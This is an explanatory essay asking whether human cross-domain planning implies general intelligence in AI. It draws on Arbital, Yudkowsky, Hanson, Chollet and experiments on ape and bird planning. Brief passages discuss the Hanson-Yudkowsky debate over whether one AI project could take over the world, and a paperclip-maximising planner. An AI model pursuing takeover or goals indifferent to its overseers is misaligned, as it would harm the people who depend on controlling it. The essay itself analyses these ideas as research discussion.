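# Does the generality of human planning imply general intelligence in artificial agents?

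## What is being asked, and what planning and general intelligence mean

Cross-domain planning is the ability to choose an action now by following its effects through several unrelated subjects. A stock example comes from Arbital, an online reference work whose articles on AI safety are largely by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A chess player makes a good move to win a game, wins the tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. The rules of chess don't cover the later steps, so planning them all requires the player to know something about tournaments, money, car hire and roads too. Arbital calls this ability "cross-domain consequentialism", where a domain is a subject area with its own objects and regularities, and "consequentialism" means choosing actions by their effects, not the ethical theory.

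Chess programs have planned far ahead within chess for decades, but they don't plan everyday tasks such as buying milk. The generality of human planning may only clarify what people mean by a "general" artificial agent, or it may prove that engineers could build one, or even give a reason to expect that they will. These conclusions need different evidence, and they are easy to confuse because "planning" and "general intelligence" each have several meanings.

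### The four parts of planning

According to Arbital, a planner forecasts the outcomes of different actions, ranks possible outcomes from worse to better, searches for actions whose forecast outcomes rank high, and carries out the best one it finds.

A small case shows the parts at work. A traveller at home who leaves now will reach the airport two hours before the flight. Should the traveller leave now, or wait? The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg put numbers on this choice, which Smithsonian magazine's *If You've Never Missed a Flight, You're Probably Wasting Your Time* recounts. An hour of waiting at the airport costs one "util", a unit of how much something matters to a person, and missing the flight costs six. The expected utility of each departure time is then

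−(hours of waiting) − (chance of missing the flight) × (cost of missing it).

| Departure | Wait at airport | Chance of missing flight | Expected utility if a miss costs 6 | Expected utility if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 hours | 2% | −2.12 | −3.00 |
| In half an hour | 1.5 hours | 5% | −1.80 | −4.00 |
| In an hour | 1 hour | 15% | −1.90 | −8.50 |

If the penalty for missing the flight is six, the traveller should stay at home for another half hour. For someone who dreads missing a flight, the article suggests a penalty of 50, and that person should leave at once. Both travellers rank the outcomes in the same order, preferring to catch the flight and to wait less. They differ only in how much worse they consider a missed flight. A ranking alone is therefore not enough for a planner who faces uncertainty, who also needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each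 outcome.

The percentages in the table are the forecasts, the utils are the ranking, and the search is trivial because Ellenberg supplied the options. Outside textbooks, planners have to find the options themselves. A chess program does this by trying moves, then replies, then replies to those, and the number of steps it looks ahead is its search depth. People often work backward from the goal instead, which Arbital calls backward chaining. They start from the milk, ask what would bring it about, ask the same of that, and stop when they reach something they can do now. Few people who started from the milk would arrive at a plan that begins with a chess move. If each of the six steps from the move to the milk had an independent 90% chance of working, the whole plan would work only about 53% of the time, and getting milk from a neighbour is more likely to succeed.

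Long chains are therefore fragile, and search depth alone does not measure how demanding they are. A chess program that looks thirty moves ahead needs only one set of rules, whereas the milk planner may look only six steps ahead but needs a usable model of every domain involved. A single gap, such as not knowing that car hire requires a driving licence, makes the forecast unreliable for every later step.

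### Ends, means and behaviour that only looks planned

Arbital observes that people go to the airport to be in Oxford tomorrow, not because they like airports. Their preference for being at the airport is instrumental, meaning it exists because of what the airport leads to, and it vanishes if the airline cancels the flight. A final preference is for something the planner wants for its own sake. The last item in a story need not be final, since the milk may be for tea and the tea for a guest. The first item may also be wanted for its own sake, since plenty of people would play the chess tournament for no money.

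It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system has preferences about outcomes, because much behaviour looks planned but is not. Neither spiders nor natural selection has foresight, but it is a fair approximation to say that spiders build webs in order to catch prey, because over millions of years ancestors whose webs caught food left more descendants. Arbital calls this "pseudoconsequentialism" and also applies the term to a program that has learned the video game Pong by reinforcement, that is, by repeating whatever earned points before. Such a program may have no model of what will happen if the paddle moves left. Similarly, a rat that has learned a series of turns through a maze may have no model of where each turn leads.

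Planned behaviour and behaviour shaped by rewards or selection may look the same while the surroundings stay the same. When something changes, an explicit planner that learns of the change can revise its forecast and act differently the first time, whereas a shaped habit continues until new rewards or new generations reshape it. Arbital gives the example of human genes, which selection favoured because of their effects on reproduction in ancestral conditions. Selection did not promptly adjust when people invented birth control. The corresponding test for a machine is to change the game and watch its first few moves.

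### Senses of general intelligence

The oldest technical sense of general intelligence comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he proposed a single factor, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the strongest common component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human scores, and stresses that *g* describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many there are. For example, if a species of beetle could do only five things, and any beetle good at one was good at all five, the species would have a very strong *g* factor but almost no breadth. The correlation also doesn't establish that one mental capacity causes all the scores. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that many other causal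 structures would produce the same statistical pattern.

A *g* factor also needs a population, so a lone machine cannot have one. Krakauer used language models as the population and AI benchmarks as the tests. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group had only four models, so the drop may be noise. The best scores on every major benchmark rose throughout, and a *g* factor can weaken mathematically while the abilities behind it grow.

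People who contrast humans with other animals usually use "general intelligence" to mean breadth, the range of domains a creature can learn without an instinct for them. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, can learn calculus and how to build skyscrapers. The milk example uses this sense and adds planning, because the planner has to learn several domains and then combine them in one plan. Breadth is also distinct from level of ability. A mind could be worse than a person at most things and still be able to learn an enormous variety of them, so it would be general without being human-level AI.

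In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence differently, as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks. He argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine because its developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. Given unlimited examples, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master a video game without getting any closer to learning anything else. Chess skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general capacity to learn, while a program may have used a method that doesn't help with other tasks.

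Chollet's approach led to a series of tests, and the latest, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), comes close to testing planning directly. It places a system in unfamiliar turn-based environments with no instructions and no stated objective. The system has to explore, work out what counts as success, and plan how to achieve it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. In the same table, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, has 96.5% on the first edition of the test, which requires inferring a rule from examples, but 2.55% on the third, so skill at inferring rules from examples does not guarantee skill at exploring and planning. The perfect score is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar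 rules and plan with them. It is weaker evidence about chains that run from a game to a car-hire desk, because each test environment is small and self-contained.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine. They took ten definitions by psychologists and distilled their common features into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula averages performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simple ones. It gives planning no special place, so a system that never forecast anything could in principle score well. They quote a statement by 52 experts that lists planning among the abilities that make up intelligence, but answer that intelligence is the *effect* of such abilities, and that other abilities, including some that humans lack, might have the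 same effect. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, traces Chollet's definition back to theirs but sets a different standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bennett's AGI is an "artificial scientist" that can prioritise, plan and perform useful experiments, so a system that could not plan would fail this standard by definition.

The last sense compares AI with an educated person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten broad abilities, following a standard theory in psychology, and gives each 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scores 27 and GPT-5 scores 57, and both score zero on long-term memory storage. Planning is worth one point. The sample question asks for a 14-day trip with four days in London,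 five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, where the traveler must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14 and the only direct flights are to and from London. (Reykjavik, then London, then Bucharest works if a travel day counts for both cities.) GPT-5 earned the planning point, but this sample question involves only timetables.

So a machine could score 99 on this scale with no ability to plan, and GPT-5 has full marks for planning while falling far short of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring human-level AI, and they warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) draws the stricter conclusion that the systems of 2025 fail the educated-adult standard however good their best scores are, because the standard requires matching an educated adult across the whole profile of abilities. Whether those systems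 were "generally intelligent" therefore depends on which of these definitions is used.

### Three claims about machines

The *definition claim* is that human cross-domain planning gives a clear meaning to "general artificial agent": a machine that can learn many domains and plan through them as people do. This is the easiest of the claims to defend, because a term can have a clear meaning even if the thing it describes is impossible, as with "perpetual-motion machine". The one real difficulty is that "as people do" could refer to the mental process or only to the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, and that a definition is a bad place to settle it. On that advice, a machine qualifies if it can learn and plan across domains with human-like results, whatever process it uses.

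The *possibility claim* is that a machine can plan generally because humans do. Unlike the definition, it assumes that human brains do this by means that some machine could reproduce or replace. Even if that assumption is true, it does not show what engineers will build. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but a forecaster who concluded in 1850 that passenger aircraft would flap their wings would have been wrong. Similarly, general planners might be possible, but industry might find it cheaper to build many specialised systems.

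The *forecast claim* is that sufficiently capable AI systems will be general planners with preferences over outcomes. It could come true even if the definition claim were mistaken. Suppose the most capable systems all turn out to be such planners, but someone also builds a weaker machine that forecasts nothing and has trained responses so varied that it achieves modest goals almost anywhere. By Legg and Hutter's standard, the weaker machine would also be a general agent. Human-style planning would then be one way of being general rather than the definition of generality, but the forecast would still be correct.

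The forecast also has two halves that need separate support. A navigation app plans a route to any address but has no preference about where anybody ends up. A system can plan on request, even very broadly, without wanting anything. Arbital nevertheless gives reasons to think that consequentialism will be hard to keep out of powerful systems. One is that people who propose to build a harmless question-answering machine often intend to ask it for plans. Another is that natural selection, which does not plan, selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who plan explicitly, and training might likewise produce a machine that does. Human evolution shows that this can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the same process, selecting for the same thing for just as long, also produced spiders and butterflies.

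## The argument from human dam-builders to general machines

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both largely by instinct. A human engineer inherits no instinct for either structure and has to learn how both work, but can then design a dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. Yudkowsky (2013) uses this comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to show what is unusual about human intelligence, having first made it in blog posts in 2008.

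Yudkowsky gave an earlier example, about planning, in 2007. A male squirrel that eats a nut today is more likely to have offspring months later. He digests the nut, stores some of the energy as fat, lives off the fat through the winter and finds a mate, and his sperm fertilises an egg. No squirrel can trace that chain, and Yudkowsky thinks only humans can imagine one that is so long and abstract and crosses so many domains. He grants that chimpanzees can work backward through a short series of locked boxes, so his claim is about crossing domains rather than planning in general.

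Squirrels manage without tracing the chain because they like the taste of calorie-rich food. Earlier squirrels without that preference left fewer descendants, so the squirrel's inherited preferences already reflect the link between calories and offspring. Its brain has the much easier job of learning which foods contain calories, and it gets feedback soon after each meal.

Natural selection is therefore a second process that gets results through long chains of causes in unrelated domains. It needs no model of digestion, winter or courtship, because real stomachs, winters and mates determine which genes spread. But it is slow, and many animals die in the process. A simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population, and complicated organs take thousands or millions. Selection also cannot give squirrels inborn knowledge of where a particular nut tree is,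 because the tree will be gone long before the genes change. A squirrel can learn the location in an afternoon, but it will never learn to build a glider, whereas selection has slowly produced flying squirrels. Humans combine the breadth of selection with the speed of a brain, because they can forecast consequences instead of waiting for them.

This second example supports the view that machines could act effectively across domains, because it shows that a process can do so without a mind. But it also shows that a process can be broad without planning, since selection involves no forecasting.

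### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do this only in chess, so "cross-domain" excludes it. The word "efficient" excludes natural selection.

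A broad range of abilities can defeat great power in a single domain. Yudkowsky suggests that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. Deep Blue filled two tall cabinets, so unplugging it would have been easier. It examined hundreds of millions of moves a second, but it calculated only chess moves, so it could neither foresee such an attack nor respond to it.

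Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on the optimization part:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose an engineer could build any of 1,024 dams and ranks them all from best to worst. If the engineer builds the fourth-best, four of the 1,024 are at least that good, or 1 in 256, so the result scores log₂ 256, or 8 bits. The best dam scores 10 bits. The score measures how small a target the engineer hit, not how much it mattered. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a single switch determines whether the world survives, and setting it correctly scores one bit.

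When Yudkowsky proposed this measure, the economist Robin Hanson commented that it was not yet clear how it differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky had already planned to address this in his next post, where he divides the result by the resources used. Some such correction is necessary because blind guessing can reach any score with enough tries. Someone who picks designs at random needs about a thousand tries to get a ten-bit result, about a million for twenty bits and about a billion for thirty, so a high score may only reflect many tries. Yudkowsky cites a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that one graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. He explains that the student can rule out whole classes of designs without testing each one, although he treats this as a hypothesis about humans and leaves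 it out of the definition.

Dividing optimization power by the resources used is hard because computing time, energy and past experience come in different units. A literal ratio can also mislead. A person who flips the one-bit switch spends almost no energy, and so may score more bits per calorie than Kasparov did in a whole match. The ratio is therefore useful mainly for comparing two methods of doing the same task. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and he offers the measure as an ideal to compare methods against.

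Yudkowsky also doesn't insist on a precise definition of intelligence. He recommends pointing to examples of it, at least until someone has a good theory. Early chemists who defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance they wrongly thought burning things gave off, would have built a mistake into their question. They would have done better to point at the hot, bright stuff coming out of the sticks. A defender of the definition claim can follow this advice by pointing to people who plan across domains and calling a machine general if it can do the same.

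### The argument in steps

Written out in order, the case for general machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans master many domains that their ancestors did not evolve to handle.
2. The best explanation is that these domains have underlying cognitive subproblems in common, and that human brains are unusually good at solving them.
3. An engineer can describe forecasting, ranking and searching without mentioning humans or brains.
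4. Therefore, a machine could solve the same subproblems and plan across domains as humans do.

The definition claim depends mainly on premise 3. Premise 1 supplies the example. Premise 2 is unnecessary, because a machine that could learn and plan across the same range of domains as humans would fit the definition even if every human ability had its own separate cause.

Premise 3 does not establish the conclusion, because a procedure can be clearly described and still be impossible to run. A programmer can describe perfect chess in a few lines, by following every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move that guarantees the best result, but no computer could finish that calculation. The human brain shows that planning across domains is feasible, since it is a physical object that does this with limited matter and time. The possibility claim therefore needs premise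 1 and an unlisted assumption, that a machine could reproduce or replace whatever physical processes the brain uses. It needs neither premise 3 nor premise 2, because even if the brain used thousands of unrelated methods, engineers could in principle copy them all.

Premise 2 matters most for the forecast. If human breadth comes from a modest set of shared abilities, developers who push a system to do well at a few hard tasks may also get competence at many others, whether or not they wanted it. If not, each domain will cost extra, and companies may pay only for the ones they can sell. Arbital traces much of the disagreement about AI safety to this point, because people who believe in shared subproblems expect a machine that can do one thing to be close to doing another. The forecast also needs a reason to think that general planners will have preferences over outcomes, and none of the premises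 provides one.

### The case for shared subproblems

Few people would dispute premise 1. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrate it with a falcon and a whale. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Each would die in the other's environment. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they designed, although none of their ancestors survived by doing either.

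Arbital gets from there to premise 2 with the example of an ancient Greek who knows nothing about brains. The Greek would probably conclude that a captain, a smith and a soldier have separate talents, since ships seem very different from anvils and a man who can fight with a spear still has to learn the sword. Someone who has heard of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, might notice that all three trades involve correcting one's movements in real time. All three may also involve assembling small routines into larger ones, which is one hypothesis about what the cerebral cortex does. A species whose brains did these two jobs better would be better at all three trades. Arbital describes this illustration as deliberately oversimplified and says the true story involves far more than two shared jobs.

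The example makes shared subproblems easier to imagine, but any two tasks share something if described vaguely enough. Saying that captains and smiths both "solve problems", for instance, explains nothing. Premise 2 is informative only if the shared part accounts for most of the difficulty of learning each trade. A good smith can't captain a ship to Egypt without training, so the shared part explains at most why the smith could learn to.

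Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose to judge generality by how much a mind learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual trips, but Beth can find her way to a new address or around a traffic jam. Some learning clearly carries over better than other learning, but Beth's map covers only one town. In the next town, she would need her skill at learning maps. Premise 2 is about skills like this one, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature theory of them. They can say that one mind is more general than another if it predicts and steers in a wider range of environments, but they have no way to count the environments.

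A second analogy concerns which differences a theory of intelligence should explain. According to Arbital, someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not measure a "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeons turn fastest. Similarly, a theory of intelligence should explain the difference between people and chimpanzees, not the differences between people that the *g* factor describes. Yudkowsky has nevertheless used *g* as supporting evidence, while calling it "pretty weak". The analogy is sound as advice about where to look, but it doesn't show what anyone will find, since birds could have turned out to stay up by one principle or by a dozen.

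Arbital also argues that people underestimate how much different tasks have in common. Learning about the brain made the similarities between sailing and smithing easier to see, and if people can predict that learning more would move their opinions further in the same direction, they should move their opinions now. This reasoning is valid, but a sceptic would dispute the direction. Neuroscientists also discover specialised brain regions, and someone who expects more of these discoveries should move towards thinking that tasks have less in common.

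Arbital's articles also don't claim that every task requires general intelligence. They note that some people seriously but wrongly predicted that superhuman Go would require it. Real pairs of tasks share more than playing tic-tac-toe and recognising cats, which have very little in common, but less than driving blue cars and driving red ones, which takes a single skill.

### How a machine might differ from a person

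Proponents of the argument do not expect a general machine to resemble a human being. Humans evolved from earlier primates and kept many specialized adaptations for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine might lack all of these and still learn a wide range of subjects. It would then be general without being human-level and, as Arbital suggests, unlike any known person or animal.

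An AI might also be more general than any human if it could give itself purpose-built machinery for each new subject. People have to write software using brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, which Arbital gives as the reason they program poorly. No mind could be perfectly general, though. If someone scrambles a long random string with a secure one-way code, a tiny program that already contains the string can output it, but a vastly more intelligent machine without access to that program can't recover it.

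The most important difference concerns goals. Yudkowsky defends the Orthogonality Thesis, which holds that a highly capable mind could have almost any preferences. One of his main arguments describes how such a mind could be built. Suppose a machine can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips would exist if it took a given action. If we connect those answers to its motors so that it always takes the action with the highest number, it will pursue paperclips as competently as it answers the question. It will not reprogram itself to pursue something nicer, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

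This is a good argument that general planning does not imply human values. But the construction starts with a machine that can forecast the effects of any action and has no preferences until somebody connects the motors. It therefore supports the possibility of an excellent forecaster without preferences as much as that of a paperclip maximiser, and it does not show which of them developers are likely to build.

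### Hanson's alternative

Robin Hanson thinks the engineer and the bee differ for another reason. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated at length, on the blog they then shared, whether a single AI project could improve its own system so fast that it would take over the world. The answer depends partly on what makes a mind capable, so they argued about that too. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011.

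Hanson separates a mind's architecture, its overall design for learning and thinking, from its content, the particular facts, skills and habits that fill it. He thinks people owe most of their abilities to content that accumulated in small pieces over a very long time, with only occasional changes of architecture. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is mostly architecture, and is about being able to learn many things rather than knowing them already. In the 2011 debate, Hanson compared intelligence to the quality of a great city like New York, which he said comes from thousands of little things and can't be found in any one part. Yudkowsky compared intelligence to a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

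On Hanson's view, the honeycomb dam looks less like a feat of one versatile brain. The engineer knows about rivers, concrete and load-bearing shapes because earlier people worked this out and taught it. The falcon and whale examples can be read the same way, since nobody designed a submarine from scratch. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023), published in a journal issue titled "The Collective in the Individual", starts from nearly the same achievements, including flight and the exploration of the ocean depths.

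Hanson argues that humans' key advantage over chimpanzees was accumulating insights through culture. Language made those insights more precise and portable, and free hands and wider ranges made them more useful. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then it grows. A small difference between two species could thus have led to an enormous difference in what they achieved, without any great improvement in the architecture of individual brains. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists in human society. Hanson replied that people have domesticated very few species, and that most animals refuse to take orders they are intelligent enough to understand.

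The second reply is weak. Refusing orders might explain why chimpanzees don't hold simple jobs, but it doesn't explain why even a cooperative one never learns algebra. The point about culture is much stronger, but it still requires a difference between brains. A species can benefit from language and a large body of knowledge from others only if it can acquire them, and that ability is itself very general. Hanson's explanation gives this ability a smaller role.

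For AI, Hanson drew on the experience of the researcher Douglas Lenat, who had built Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. Lenat concluded from it that machines learned slowly because they knew so little, and he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc had a lot of content and still didn't learn fast. He had also expected machines to use Cyc's orderly database well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models used ordinary writing first. Their success counts heavily against entering knowledge by hand. It counts less against Hanson's broader view, because ordinary writing is a large body of accumulated human content. But one general method of learning absorbed all of it, as someone on Yudkowsky's side would have hoped.

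Hanson accepts that general machines are possible but disputes premise 2. He expects superintelligent machines to exist eventually, and to owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power. If he is right, the forecast could still come true, but general planners would arrive gradually, as many developers added many small pieces, and competence in one domain would be weaker evidence of competence in another.

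### Arguing from a single species

An inference to the best explanation favours the hypothesis that makes the evidence least surprising. The evidence for premise 2 at first seems abundant, because humans outperform chimpanzees in thousands of domains. Arbital argues that it would be a strange coincidence if humans could both land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem but the two abilities had nothing in common.

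Human successes in thousands of domains are not independent observations, because the same species built probes and proved theorems, using the same brains, languages, schools and libraries. Humans differ from chimpanzees in all of these respects at once. A patient who takes five medicines together and recovers from twenty symptoms has good evidence that something in the mixture worked, but the number of symptoms doesn't help identify which medicine it was.

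The comparison does rule out a separate human instinct for each modern skill, because our ancestors did not build space probes. These skills must have some common cause. Arbital's hypothesis is hardly more specific: some set of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources made humans better at a broad set of shared subproblems. Hanson could accept most of this and add that the procedures mainly help people learn from each other. Stated this loosely, premise 2 is very probably true, but it is too weak to predict which abilities a machine will acquire together.

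Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue set at the dawn of humanity between a believer, who expects great things of the new brains, and a sceptic. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with the hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer suggests several reasons why they might not be, including compound interest on early learning and a threshold where one missing part makes the difference between walking and flying, but cannot say which is correct. When a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky answered that it was one, and that if it had proved anything the debate would have ended there. Five years later, *New report*, his outline of the 2013 paper, still listed as a topic for analysis how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from individual humans being smarter and how much from a one-time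 gain during the transition to humans.

A single success is also a poor guide to how hard it was to achieve. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that it had evolved on theirs, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failures. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this selection effect in a paper on evolutionary arguments for AI. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, they also argued that computers would need more than another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to match the computing power of the entire evolution of intelligence. This doesn't weaken the possibility claim, which requires only one success, but engineers who want results sooner need a shortcut, such as a compact set of shared subproblems.

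Researchers might separate architecture from content by studying cases that have one without the other, but comparing more domains within the same species will not do this. People stranded where their ancestors never lived have the whole human architecture but lack the local knowledge that others have gathered there. If versatile individual brains explain most of human success, these people should be able to work out how to survive.

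## Apes, ravens and stranded explorers: what sets human planning apart

Apes and ravens provide the opposite test to stranded explorers. They learn far less from one another than people do, so most of their planning must come from the individual animal. If an ape planned much as people do, individual planning could not explain why people build dams and apes don't.

### What apes and birds can plan

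In the 1960s, the German zoologist Jürgen Döhl tested a chimpanzee named Julia on a series of locked boxes. Julia had to choose between two keys. Each opened a box containing the key to another box, and so on through as many as five boxes, but only one of the two series ended in food. The lids were transparent, so she could inspect every key first, and she learned to start with the right one by working backward from the food. This is real backward chaining, but it was easy because everything Julia had to consider was in front of her and each step (use a key, get a key) was the same as the last.

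Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested whether apes would prepare for a task they could not do yet. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, the apes first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. Then they found the container behind a Plexiglas panel, with the pipe and three useless objects nearby. They could take an object with them before leaving the room for an hour. When they returned, the panel and any objects they had left behind were gone. Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each and succeeded seven times on average, with individual totals ranging from two to 15. The two best apes then had 12 trials with a 14-hour wait. The bonobo Kuno returned with the right tool eight times and the orangutan Dokana seven times, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*.

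The grapes might have reinforced a habit of carrying the pipe. To check, Mulcahy and Call ran a version in which apes that came back with the tool got food without having to use it. Two of the four apes never brought the tool, and the other two seldom did, which suggests that the earlier apes had carried it for a purpose. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was not persuaded, telling Science News that the apes had trained with the pipe but not with the other objects. Most of them also didn't bring it back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were slowly learning to associate the pipe with grapes.

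The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, holds that only humans act to meet needs they don't currently have, as when someone shops for breakfast after a large dinner. An ape that carries a tool to get grapes later isn't necessarily a counterexample, because it may already want grapes.

*Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes how Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge challenged this hypothesis with eight western scrub-jays, birds that hide food for later. Each jay spent three mornings in a room that always had breakfast and three in a room that never did. The birds then received whole pine nuts, which they could store in either room, and they put three times as many in the room without breakfast. In a second version, one room offered peanuts and the other dog kibble, and the jays stored some peanuts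 in the kibble room and some kibble in the peanut room. They had only one chance to store anything, so they could not have learned from the results of earlier choices.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, that jays may tend to store each kind of food in places where they have not found that kind before. This would spread their supplies and make them harder to steal, and it requires memory but no foresight. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation against foresight. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation, while breakfast appeared only every other day, so a room that had lacked breakfast on two of its three mornings was due to have it next time. A bird that followed Shettleworth's rule would store more food there, and a bird that projected the pattern forward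 would store less. The jays spread their food evenly. This counts against both explanations, but only weakly against foresight, because the pattern took six days to repeat and the birds saw only nine days of it.

Jays also evolved to store food, so even real foresight about hidden nuts might not extend to anything else. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore chose two tasks for which ravens have no known instinct. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. They learned that a certain stone would open a box of food, and that a person would trade food for a token. Later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held three useless objects and either the stone or the token. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat at once.

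| Wait before using the object | Food on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The ravens' first choices were correct in all eight trials, compared with the 20–25% expected by chance, and in six of these trials the bird went on to use the object. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, so Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that planning evolved separately in the two groups. Even if they are right, raven planning is much more modest than a plan that runs from a chess move to a supermarket.

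### Foresight or learned value

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the ape and raven experiments with a learner that never forecasts anything. It relies on value spreading backward along a chain of events. Food is valuable from the start. The box gains value because food follows it, and then the stone gains value because the box follows it. Whenever an action leads to a new situation, the learner adjusts the value of that action:

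change in value = α × (inborn value of the new situation + learned value of the new situation − old value of the action).

Lind's simulation uses a learning rate α of 0.2 and updates the learned values of situations with a rule of the same form. The good food is worth 6 and the small piece on the tray is worth 2. If we ignore a small cost for each action, the value of taking the stone rises from 1 to about 3.1 over eight training trials. The value of taking the token rises to almost 6, because the ravens had 35 training trials with it. Both values end up above 2, so the learner usually passes up the food on the tray and appears to have self-control. People can come to value money in the same way, without imagining a purchase each time. The 17-hour wait makes no difference, because the values are long-term memories.

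The simulation scored too low on the stone task, but it reproduced the dip in the table's third row and the near-perfect scores in the fourth. It also gave the apes lower scores than the ravens, because the apes had less training and could not learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. A simpler learner, in which only the action just before a reward gains value, failed both experiments. Lind complains that researchers often rule out only the simplest kinds of associative learning before they conclude that an animal plans.

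Lind's result shows that the experiment can't establish whether ravens have foresight. Even the correct first choices fit his explanation, because the stone and token had already gained value in training. Osvath and Persson had acknowledged a similar problem with apes in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), where they allowed that a well-trained ape might pick a token because of its past rewards and only later remember that it could trade it. Osvath and Kabadayi have since defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of the senses, in domains for which the animal has no predisposition. Lind's learner meets this definition, but it doesn't forecast outcomes and compare them. It is closer to what Arbital calls pseudoconsequentialism.

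A better test would change which tool is useful. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), crows saw an apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had just seen and ignored tools that had been useful before. A fixed value for each tool can't explain this, but values that depended on a memory of the apparatus could.

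### Preparing for more than one future

The animals in these experiments had already practised the task they would face. In *Future thinking*, Seed and Dickerson (2016) object that such training removes the uncertainty that makes planning hard. By contrast, a traveller who packs both a raincoat and sunglasses has to consider two kinds of weather and may encounter only one.

In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf introduced a simple test of this ability. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The reward can come out of either exit, so the only way to be sure of catching it is to hold a hand under each. Four-year-old children did this immediately and kept doing it. Two-year-olds, three chimpanzees and five orangutans mostly covered only one exit. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* (2024), Redshaw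 and Suddendorf report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys across their studies covered both exits at some point without having seen it done. All five went back to covering one, which suggests that they had not grasped why using two hands worked.

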